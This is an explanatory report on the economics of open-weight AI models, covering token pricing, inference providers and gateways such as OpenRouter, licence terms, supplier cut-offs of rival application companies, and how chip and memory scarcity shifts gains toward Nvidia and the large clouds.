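# Who gains from open-weight AI models: inference providers, startups and small businesses

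## How an open-weight model reaches a paying customer

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, sell access to it or train it further, within the limits of its licence. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only the developer and its chosen partners hold the weights, and everyone else rents access. Since about 2023, firms have built businesses hosting open-weight models, mostly ones that others paid to train. They sell the output to software companies, which sell finished products to shops, clinics, law offices and the public. The argument over open weights is largely about who ends up with the money from these sales.

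### Weights, inference and tokens

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that calculates with them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, and its files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Training sets the numbers once, at great expense. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Economists use that word for estimating parameters from data, which is closer to what AI engineers call training (Nagle and Yue 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*).

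Sellers of inference charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one. They quote a price per million tokens, which is higher for output (the text the model generates) than for input (the text a customer sends). Output costs more because it takes more work. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the hardware can process a whole prompt in a single pass but has to generate an answer step by step. The bill can also include reasoning tokens, the intermediate working that some models generate before the answer, and cached input. With caching, when many requests begin with the same long instructions, the seller can store the processed version and charge much less for reusing it.

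Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Suppose a program that answers customers' emails sends the model 10,000 tokens of instructions, order history and question, and gets 1,000 tokens back. Each email costs six cents, four for the input and two for the output. If 8,000 of the input tokens are standing instructions already in the cache, at $0.20 per million, the total falls to just under three cents. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs $2 for input, $10 for output and the same $0.20 for cached input, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The same email would cost three cents without the cache and about 1.6 cents with it.

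Comparisons of price per token are rough because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a model with a low token price can still be expensive to use. Anthropic cut its token prices by 20% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but Franzen reports the company's claim that typical work became about 40% cheaper because the newer model also needs fewer tokens.

### Renting a closed model

Suppose a small online shop pays a monthly subscription for that email program. The shop is the end customer, and the firm that wrote the program is the application company. When an email arrives, the program assembles a prompt and sends it over an API, the interface that lets one company's software send requests to a model another company runs. If the application company has chosen Claude, the request goes to Anthropic, which runs the model and returns a draft reply. The shop pays a flat fee, but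 the application company pays Anthropic by the token, so it makes less profit when the shop receives more email.

Anthropic in turn buys computing, much of it from the large cloud companies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, read the company's filing for its stock-market listing as showing that it has committed to pay cloud companies billions of dollars, while its own customers can leave at any time. Part of the shop's subscription therefore passes through two companies to a third that sells computing.

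The application company could also buy the same model from one of those clouds. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all carry Opus 5.5, according to Impress Watch's *Claude Opus 5.5登場 Fable 5.1並みの性能をOpus 5より40%安価に* (2026). A company that already has an Azure contract may prefer this, because it gets one bill and one set of security rules. But the clouds do not compete much on the model's price. Demirer and colleagues note that selling through several clouds lets a developer reach more buyers while keeping control of access terms and pricing. Nagle and Yue count the partner clouds together with the developer, reasoning that the clouds do not compete with it.

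### Renting an open-weight model

Suppose the application company chooses Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has put the weights on Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open models publish their files. An inference provider, a company that runs models and sells access to them, downloads the files, loads them onto its own or rented processors, and opens an API. Together AI, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Groq and Cerebras are all inference providers. Much of the software they need is free. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page, includes the few commands that start it under vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The providers compete on price, speed and reliability, and much of their engineering goes into getting more tokens per second out of the same machine.

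Many of these APIs copy the format of OpenAI's, so an application company can switch hosts by changing a web address, a key and a model name. A careful company will still test the new host before using it to serve customers.

Under the most permissive licences, a host owes the developer nothing, and the whole token price stays with the host and its suppliers. Kimi K3's licence, however, has a hosting clause that requires larger companies selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. On the day the K3 weights appeared, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 and $15. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* also lists the newer model at Moonshot's price of $2 and $10. The hosting clause may be one reason hosts did not undercut Moonshot at once, but the high cost of serving so large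 a model could also explain it, and list prices alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

OpenRouter is a gateway, a service that gives application companies one API and one account for many models and hosts. It sends each request to a provider that hosts the chosen model, selecting by price, or by speed if the customer prefers, and tries the next provider if that one returns an error. OpenRouter adds no markup to the provider's token price but charges a 5.5% fee when a customer buys credit, so $1,000 worth of tokens costs $1,055. On the three-cent email, the fee is about a sixth of a cent. Customers who already have an account with a provider can use that account through OpenRouter instead of buying credit, and on the pay-as-you-go plan they pay OpenRouter no fee on the first $25,000 of this usage each month.

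Gateways earn a thin margin on a large volume. OpenRouter (2026) reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day in August. At that rate, it would take about ten days to handle the just over 100 trillion tokens that Demirer and colleagues counted for almost all of 2025. Also in August, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which then offered more than 400 models from over 80 providers. Most public data on model use comes from gateways, but it calls for some caution because Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the inference market in 2025. Hugging Face runs a similar service alongside its file store, and its *Inference Providers documentation* describes the same arrangement of one account, one bill and a choice of hosts.

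A large cloud provider can also sit between the inference provider and the customer. By the end of July 2026, Azure customers could buy Kimi K3 through Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Moonshot trained the model and Fireworks runs it. Microsoft handles purchasing, identity checks, billing and governance, so it keeps the customer relationship.

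| Actor | What it sells | Whom it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Moonshot, Anthropic) | Inference through its own API; sometimes licences to hosts | Clouds and chip makers, for training and inference |
| Inference provider (Together AI, Fireworks) | Tokens from models it did not train, or whole machines by the hour | Owners or makers of hardware; the developer, if the licence requires it |
| Gateway (OpenRouter) | One account for many hosts | The inference provider, at its list price |
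| Application company | A finished product, often by subscription | A gateway, a host, a cloud or the developer, mostly by the token |
| End customer | Its own goods or services | The application company |

### Self-hosting and post-training

An application company or a large end customer can also run the weights itself, without an inference provider. This is called self-hosting, whether the company owns the machines or rents them. Prompts never leave hardware that the company controls, which matters to hospitals and banks, and no one can suddenly withdraw the model. However, the company pays the same for a server whether it is busy or idle, whereas an inference provider's bill falls when there are fewer requests. This fixed cost is large for a model the size of K3.1 Pro, and many companies compromise by renting a dedicated machine that a provider keeps running for them.

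A company that downloads a model's weights can also post-train it, which means training the finished model further on the company's own data or tasks. K3.1 Pro, for example, is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. In independent test results reported by Franzen, the score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model carries out programming tasks at a command line, but only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. This kind of training evidently improves a model's practical abilities far more than its knowledge. Few startups could afford post-training on Moonshot's scale, but they can buy it on a smaller one. Together AI offers fine-tuning, a form of post-training on a set of examples, as a managed service alongside its hosting.

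### Open-weight and open-source

Many writers, including Demirer and colleagues, call all of these models open-source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, has a stricter standard for AI. Since 2024 it has required the weights, the code and an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build something equivalent. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), researchers checked sixteen notable open releases against that standard and found that none included the required account of the training data. Fully open models do exist (a Swiss public consortium published weights, data and training code together), but the hosting business does not depend on them. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 open weight rather than open-source.

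The missing data recipe is a problem for anyone who wants to rebuild the model or check what went into it, but it hardly affects a host, which needs only the weights and a licence that lets it sell access to the model. It also means that new models still come only from the few organisations able to train them, so a company that builds applications on open weights depends on a developer for the next version.

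### The releases that created the hosting business

Meta made the trade possible in July 2023 with Llama 2. Its first Llama model, released to researchers earlier that year, had a licence that ruled out commercial use. Llama 2's licence allowed it, except for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and for the first time hosts had a reasonably capable chat model to offer businesses. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released Mixtral under the Apache 2.0 licence, which imposes almost no conditions. Several hosts were selling access to it within days. Mixtral was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights to calculate each token, so a large model costs no more to run than a much smaller one. Nearly all the big open-weight models since then have used this design, including K3.1 Pro. About 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a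 time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time on mathematics and programming, and its licence let anyone sell it. It had 671 billion parameters, too many for most companies to run it themselves, which benefited companies that host models. Microsoft and Amazon both added R1 to their catalogues before the end of January. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of inference providers on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 over 2025, with more than 20 competing to serve some models.

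OpenAI followed in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Until then, Microsoft had been the only large cloud provider to sell OpenAI's models. Amazon offered the gpt-oss models on its cloud the day they came out.

The two Kimi releases of 2026 brought open weights close to the best closed models. They also changed the order of release, with Moonshot selling each model before publishing its weights. Moonshot put K3 on its own API on 16 July, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, and published the weights on 27 July. It released a technical report and some of its own serving software with the weights, as described in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. This spared hosts part of the engineering. K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, and its weights followed on 4 November. Independent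 hosts could not download K3 for the first eleven days it was on sale, or K3.1 Pro for the first twelve. These head starts were short, but they show that a developer can sell a model as closed first and release the weights later, on a date it chooses.

Chinese laboratories publish most of the open-weight models in heavy use. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026, and seven of those eight came from China. Besides Moonshot and DeepSeek, Alibaba publishes models in its Qwen series and Z.ai publishes its GLM models. Among American companies, Google publishes Gemma and OpenAI publishes gpt-oss. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). On 1 December Amazon added Ergo, which The Rundown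 AI described as an American alternative to the Chinese models in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon now develops open-weight models, sells other developers' models and rents out computing capacity.

There are three main views of who gains from open-weight models. The most hopeful is that published weights spread bargaining power, because several hosts can sell the same model, application companies can switch between them, and closed developers must take that into account when setting prices. A more sceptical view is that prices fall but the largest firms keep most of the gains, because hosts need chips and data centres that a few companies control, the big cloud providers hold the customer accounts, and closed developers still receive most of the spending. The third view is that the gains may not last, because access to open weights depends on developers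 continuing to grant it. A developer can delay releasing the files, add a licence clause on hosting, or keep its next model private.

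## The case that open weights spread access and bargaining power

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, bases its case for open weights mainly on ownership. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, opens Mozilla's report with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. He also describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. Nobody was offering to rent them such a service, and because they hold the model, nobody can take it away. Krikorian compares this to the early web, when an open community stopped one company's attempt to control how people reached it.

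Most businesses can already rent a capable model, so for them the argument for open weights is about getting better terms. Advocates expect this because hosts compete with one another, closed developers have to compete with open models, and customers can leave a supplier that has become a rival.

### Free entry

Nagle and Yue first compare how many sellers each model has. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers could buy GPT-5, then a leading closed model, only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, but they could buy DeepSeek-V3 from 16 hosts. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, three of them regional versions of Google's cloud service. All five had the same price, which suggests to Nagle and Yue that Anthropic set it.

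Suppose an efficient host spends 60 cents to generate a million tokens, counting hardware, electricity, staff and an ordinary return on capital. The first host to offer a new model charges $1. A second company can download the same files and charge 90 cents. Customers and gateways can easily switch, so the first host must cut its price or lose traffic. More companies enter until the price falls to around 60 cents, where there is no unusual profit left to attract them. None of these hosts paid to train the model, so they don't need to recover that cost. A closed developer does, and no independent host can undercut it on its own model.

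Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that Nagle compares the hosts to Red Hat, which sells support for the free Linux operating system. Customers pay such a company to keep the service running and secure. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

If this is right, customers gain far more than hosts do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes the extreme case, in which nothing keeps customers from switching between competing model providers. The providers cut prices until they earn nothing from serving customers, and then leave the market. The paper also explains why prices might stop falling sooner. If each provider has limited computing capacity, taking on one more client can become very expensive, and clients stay where they are.

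Free entry assumes that anyone may host the model, which a license clause can prevent, and that new hosts can get enough chips. It also assumes that all hosts sell the same product. They start from the same files, but their services can differ because a host may compress the weights to save memory or put too many customers on one machine. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports measurements of live services in which the same model differed between hosts in quality, speed and availability as well as price. The differences depended on the task and shifted over time.

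The paper's remedy is FACET, a routing system that tests hosts on each kind of task before sending them that work. In live use, it moved traffic from an expensive host to a much cheaper one that had passed its tests. Hosts can evidently still compete on price when their quality varies, but somebody has to pay for the testing, and a small company that cannot afford it has good reason to stay with an expensive host it knows.

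### The outside option

Competition among hosts lowers the price of open models. Advocates believe it also holds down the price of closed ones, even for customers who never switch. The technology writer Martin Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, imagines the leading closed developers all raising prices fivefold overnight. He expects that a huge number of customers would move to open-weight models, especially for less demanding work, and he thinks this prospect keeps prices down. He compares open models to generic drugs, which lead the original manufacturer to cut its price towards theirs and concentrate on newer treatments that have no generic.

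*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* similarly treats open weights as a change in the customer's outside option, which is what the customer could earn without the provider. Suppose an application company would take in $100 from a job done with a closed model, before paying for the model. With an open model, it would take in $80 and pay $10 for computing, leaving $70. It will pay the closed developer at most $30, because at any higher price it would earn more with the open model. Without an open model or another supplier, the developer could charge almost $100. The open model can therefore save the company up to $70 a job even if the company never uses it.

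Switching also means rewriting and retesting the software. If that costs $15 a job, the outside option is worth only $55, and the closed developer can charge up to $45.

Competition from open models may save customers a lot of money. Alderson says he would pay ten times today's prices without hesitating, and he thinks a few closed developers would capture much of that difference if they had no open competitors.

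Alderson borrows loosely from the theory of contestable markets, which the economist William Baumol and colleagues developed around 1980. The theory concerns markets with only one or a few sellers. If another company could enter such a market, undercut the incumbent and leave without losing its investment, the incumbent cannot keep its price far above cost, even if it has no competitors yet, because a high price would attract such an entrant. The textbook example is an airline route, where a rival can bring in an aircraft and, if fares collapse, fly it somewhere else.

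All this depends on the entrant getting its money back. The cost of training a frontier model is almost entirely sunk, meaning that a company cannot recover it on leaving the market, because a training run cannot be resold if the model fails to sell. The incumbent can also wait until the entrant has spent the money and then cut prices, and a company that foresees this will not enter. Alderson grants that the theory strictly needs sunk costs near zero and that frontier training is the opposite. He maintains that the mechanism still works because the customer's option to switch keeps prices down.

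The theory fits the hosting market fairly well. Once a developer has published a model, a host can rent processors by the hour, start selling, and stop again at little loss, because someone else has sunk the training cost. A company entering with a new model has to bear that cost itself. The pressure on closed developers therefore lasts only while someone keeps paying to train models and giving them away. Nobody can recall a published model, but it does not improve as closed models do, so it becomes a poorer substitute each month. Alderson wrote his article to warn about this, because he sees developers tightening licences and holding back their newest models.

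Some customers have built their software so tightly around one closed model that they could not realistically switch. They still benefit from open weights if the developer charges everyone the same list price, because raising it would drive away customers who can switch. But the developer may be able to charge the two groups different prices, either by negotiating large contracts one by one or by selling a cheap model where open weights compete and an expensive one where they do not. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) documents prices that differ 200-fold within a single vendor's range, a spread about ten times wider than the difference in costs. It also links major open releases to price cuts by closed competitors. Nagle and Yue also think open models probably restrain closed prices, but could not rule out other explanations, such as closed developers pricing low to drive competitors out.

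An outside option is worth little to a buyer who could not really use it. In *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that buyers need a credible right to exit, and proposes measuring it by the weeks of engineering it takes to move live traffic. Ramakrishnan runs an AI insurance business that gains from wider use of AI of any kind. He notes that changing models can look like a small routing change at the API level, but in production a company may discover that it has designed its prompts, tools and safeguards around one model's behavior. The company has a credible exit only if it knows how long a move would take, how much performance it would lose and what it would have to rebuild.

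The argument that open models give buyers bargaining power assumes that these models stay close enough in quality, and moving to them stays cheap enough, for a closed developer to lose real revenue if it raises prices. Nagle told Eastwood that moving may be cheaper in the long run but will be costly in the short run, and he accepts this as a valid reason for staying with a closed model. Mozilla's survey of developers also gives some grounds for doubt. Teams using open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than teams using closed ones, a gap Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than capability.

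### When the supplier is also a rival

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, is more concerned with providers' power over their customers than with price. In a LinkedIn post reported in The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’*, he warned that closed providers are gaining "immense leverage". He argued that when a company connects a model to its internal documents and systems, the provider sees how the business works and learns from it. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* quotes his charge that some labs have a record of "going after their most successful customers" with this information. He wants companies to adopt open models, keep their data in open systems and train models on their own operations, though he admits that this means rebuilding much of their IT.

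Mensch offered no evidence that any provider had used customer data to pick its targets, as The Next Web points out. His complaint that providers force customers to let them retain data has slightly more support. A US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs during a copyright case, but the order excluded enterprise customers and API customers with zero-retention agreements, and the court later lifted it. Mistral also sells the tools that Mensch recommends. His argument is stronger about developers that compete with their own customers. Two makers of coding assistants lost access to models, or were told they would, after a rival developer moved to buy them.

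Windsurf sells a coding assistant and paid for access to Claude to run it. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought directly for the Claude 3.x models, with less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. The press was then reporting that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that these reports were the main reason, and said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also cited a shortage of computing capacity and a wish for lasting partnerships, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

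However, Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that nobody had confirmed the purchase and that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent. The deal fell through the following month. Anthropic had launched its own coding assistant, Claude Code, in May, so it was already competing with Windsurf.

The second company was Cursor. SpaceX, which by then owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would wind down the contract under which Cursor offered OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk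 had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but decided not to supply its next model, Astra, citing its responsibility for how customers use more capable models.

Cursor could absorb the loss more easily than Windsurf. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Cursor also offered models from Anthropic, Google and its new owner. Truell still complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business.

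Both suppliers had understandable reasons, and few companies would happily supply a competitor's subsidiary, but the application company loses access whatever the motive. It can also lose access when no rivalry is involved. Ramakrishnan recounts that three days after Claude Fable 5 went online in 2026, a US export order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so it shut off access for everyone until 1 July.

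The developer of an open-weight model has much less of this power. It can close a customer's account, but the customer can buy the same model from another host or run it on rented machines. Still, Cursor was protected mostly by having several closed suppliers and an owner with its own model. An open-weight model would have helped Windsurf only to the extent that its users were willing to program with something other than Claude.

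The EU's Data Act gives some help to customers who want to leave a cloud provider. Since September 2025 it has let them switch on two months' notice and move their assets within 30 days, and from January 2027 the old provider may not charge for the move, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Nobody has yet ruled on whether access to a model through an API counts as a cloud service under these rules. Even if it does, the rules don't protect customers whose supplier stops serving them. European developers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor had only the notice period in a contract they had never seen. The switching rights, as The Next Web describes them, also don't entitle a departing customer to a copy of the model's weights.

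### Slower service instead of a shutoff

A supplier can also hurt a rival without cutting it off. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026), an essay on antitrust law, lists less visible ways to do this. A closed developer decides whose requests it processes first, how many requests each customer may send, how long a prompt can be and who gets new features. If its own coding assistant answers in one second while a competing product on the same model takes two, programmers will notice the delay without knowing its cause. When an AI assistant chooses outside tools or services for a task, the developer decides which ones are eligible.

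None of this changes the posted price, so outsiders can hardly see it, and the developer can attribute it to capacity, safety or the prevention of abuse. Sometimes that will be true, and a developer's own product may also be faster simply because it runs in the same data centre as the model. Besanson and Celani therefore propose repeatedly testing the developer's products against those of similar customers, allowing for region, load and type of contract. They would flag a gap of more than about 15% in the time taken by the slowest responses, or in the rate of refused requests, if it lasted a week without a documented reason. They would also require developers that had become unavoidable suppliers to give rivals equal service, keep records of how their assistants choose tools, and offer similar buyers similar terms.

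Besanson (2026), in a companion paper also titled *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when a supplier would profit from serving rivals badly. In his model it does so when

α × m × u × [(1 − u) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is what the supplier gains by drawing users to its own application. α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model service, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own application, u is that application's market share, and s is the share of each rival. The right side is the income from access fees that the supplier puts at risk. A rival pays p for access, ρ is the probability that it enters the market as a customer, q is the quality of service it gets, and η measures how strongly its decision to enter or stay depends on that quality. Besanson defines η to include rivals moving their traffic to another provider. Open-weight models with several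 hosts should raise η by giving rivals alternative providers, and a higher η reduces what a supplier gains from slowing rivals down.

Besanson also considers what happens after rivals have built their products around the supplier's model. The supplier serves them well at first, to attract them, and then lets quality fall until they are about to leave. How far quality can fall depends on the profit a rival could make elsewhere, less the cost of switching. This is the same calculation as with the $70 and the $15 in the pricing example, except that the supplier gains by worsening its service instead of raising its price.

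Besanson's model is more useful than the scores he derives from it for individual companies, which he describes as a comparison of risks, not as estimates. He reports a gap in service quality of 0.27 for Google, on a scale from 0 to 1, but his formula cannot produce a gap above roughly 0.08 with the inputs he states. He found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic had favoured Claude Code over competing products that use its API.

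Withholding a model is harder to counter. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners because of its cybersecurity abilities. Besanson considers the restriction a legitimate safety measure but notes that competition among generally available models does not erode the advantage of those with access to a better one. OpenAI's refusal to supply Astra puts Cursor at a similar disadvantage. Open weights protect a company from a rival supplier only if the open model is close enough to the best closed one for the company's users to accept it. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some application companies already rely on open models being close enough, including Harvey, which sells software to lawyers and built its own model on Kimi K3.

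## The case that the largest firms keep most of the gains

Harvey did not have to train Kimi K3, but it needs processors, memory and electricity every time a lawyer uses its product. Sceptics argue that the few very large companies that control the supply of these receive much of what customers save on the model, and that these companies would have prospered even if every model had stayed closed.

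### A free model and scarce machines

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like cars and petrol. If cars become cheaper, people drive more, so oil companies sell more petrol and may be able to charge more for it. An AI model and the computing power that runs it are complements too.

Suppose customers pay $1 for a job, 60 cents for the model and 40 cents for computing, and all the available machines can do 1,000 jobs a day. Then a developer publishes an equally good model for free. If hosts can buy more machines at the old cost, they compete the price down to 40 cents, and customers save the other 60. But if nobody can get more machines this year, capacity stays at 1,000 jobs a day, while customers would want 3,000 at 40 cents. The machines' owners can then raise the price back to $1, where demand matches capacity, and keep the 60 cents that used to pay for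 the model.

Advocates of open weights mostly have the first case in mind, while sceptics mostly have the second. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how scarce computing is and how long it will stay scarce.

A company that sells a scarce product has a reason to make complementary products cheap. In *What comes next with open models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, cites a 2011 explanation of Google's strategy by the investor Bill Gurley. Google gave away its Android phone system and Chrome browser, and even paid phone makers to use Android, because it wanted no other company between its search engine and the public. It made its money from search and advertising, and kept those closed.

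Lambert doubts that many AI companies can copy this. Another copy of Android cost Google almost nothing, but taking part seriously in open models costs billions of dollars. He thinks Nvidia has "one great reason to be open", which is to sell more processors, and sees no other obvious candidate.

### Why Nvidia wants many models

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Its operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue. Nvidia profits from selling processors to hosts of open-weight models such as Kimi K3, just as it does from selling them to closed laboratories.

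Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and its interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned in November, described something close to the second case to investors. According to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), she said token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May, while the rent for a B300, a recent Nvidia processor, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. Customers were renewing leases on the much older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. She said cheap tokens had increased use so much that demand for computing grew. OpenRouter was handling 35 times as many tokens a week as a year before.

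If a host's prices and rent had changed by exactly these percentages, it would need four times as many tokens from each hour of machine time to keep rent at the same share of its revenue. This is only a rough estimate, because the two percentages cover different periods. The rents also don't show how much of the demand for chips came from open models, because closed models run on the same chips.

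Nvidia has gained mostly by selling more. Its gross margin rose only slightly, from 73.4% a year earlier to 74.8% in the latest quarter, even though chip rents rose fast over that period. The higher rents on chips already installed go to the chips' owners, including the large cloud companies.

Nvidia also has defensive reasons to support open weights. CTech's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* notes that some of Nvidia's biggest customers are designing their own chips to depend on it less. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop a chip. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, and he deliberately leaves Google out of his essay. Chinese open models are a second threat to Nvidia because they increasingly run well on other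 companies' processors. Nvidia's own open models, the Nemotron series, give developers a reason to stay with Nvidia, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*. Digitimes reports that building them also helps Nvidia design its hardware.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) calculates that this was about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, and concludes that Nvidia was paying for strategic position. Huang promised in Nvidia's announcement that the site would stay open to every model builder and that developers would not need Nvidia's hardware to use it. If Nvidia keeps that promise, it cannot use the site to shut out rival chips, but it can still gain from anything that makes open models easier to find and run, because many of Hugging Face's 18 million users will run them on Nvidia processors.

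### Who gets the chips

Kress said that Nvidia charges all its customers the same price, but before it ships, it checks that the site can take the equipment and that the customer has the money. It also asks some customers without an investment-grade credit rating whether anyone has committed to buying the capacity. These are reasonable precautions for a supplier that can't meet demand, but a young hosting company is much more likely to fail them than Amazon. Large cloud companies got Nvidia's newest system running about a month after delivery, half the time the previous one took. Kress estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre could earn its operator more than $10 billion extra by opening a quarter early.

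Memory is also scarce, and a host must fit all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 into fast memory before it can serve any customers. Nvidia raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mostly through multi-year memory contracts. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Smaller chip makers that might have offered hosts cheaper machines cannot buy the memory already promised to Nvidia.

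The largest buyers can also get help with credit that few hosts could expect. OpenAI is to lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity in Ohio on 20-year terms, and the chip maker Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations.

Anthropic arranged too little computing in advance and spent $5 billion on short-term capacity. This turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic could afford the mistake because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. An inference provider with the same shortage would have to turn customers away or raise its prices.

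Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscriptions within 48 hours of launch because it lacked capacity, according to Aspiring for Intelligence's *Open Weights, Many Winners*. Independent hosts with idle machines could have served the customers it turned away, but Moonshot did not release the weights until more than a week later.

Long contracts protect large companies during a chip shortage, but they can also hurt those companies if the shortage ends early. By early November Anthropic had about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, some running to 2045, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. If chips become plentiful, a new host can rent them cheaply while Anthropic still pays prices agreed during the shortage.

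### What the large clouds stand to gain

In July 2026, with officials in Washington reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations published a letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft resells OpenAI's. Google and OpenAI signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), as did Amazon, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

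The signatories argue that open weights let startups and public institutions use advanced models without training them, lower costs and keep customers from getting locked into one provider. They also ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing. This would help those startups and researchers, and much of the money spent on it would presumably go to companies that sell chips and cloud services, some of which signed the letter.

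McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* explains that a business may hesitate to build an important process around one supplier's model. Microsoft can reassure such customers by offering many models on one platform, and it earns money whichever model they pick. For example, Microsoft sells Kimi K3 through its Foundry platform, while Fireworks runs the model.

Amazon and Google have more mixed interests. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and sells Claude on its cloud, so it loses something when a customer moves from Claude to an open model. But it still gets the hosting revenue if the customer runs the open model on Amazon's machines. Amazon also has its own open model, Ergo. Google sells its closed Gemini models, publishes the open Gemma series and designs its own AI chips. It has also invested in Anthropic, and Sacra puts Anthropic's hosting commitment to Google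 at $121.3 billion or more. Both companies can therefore earn money from closed and open models, so they have little reason to oppose open weights.

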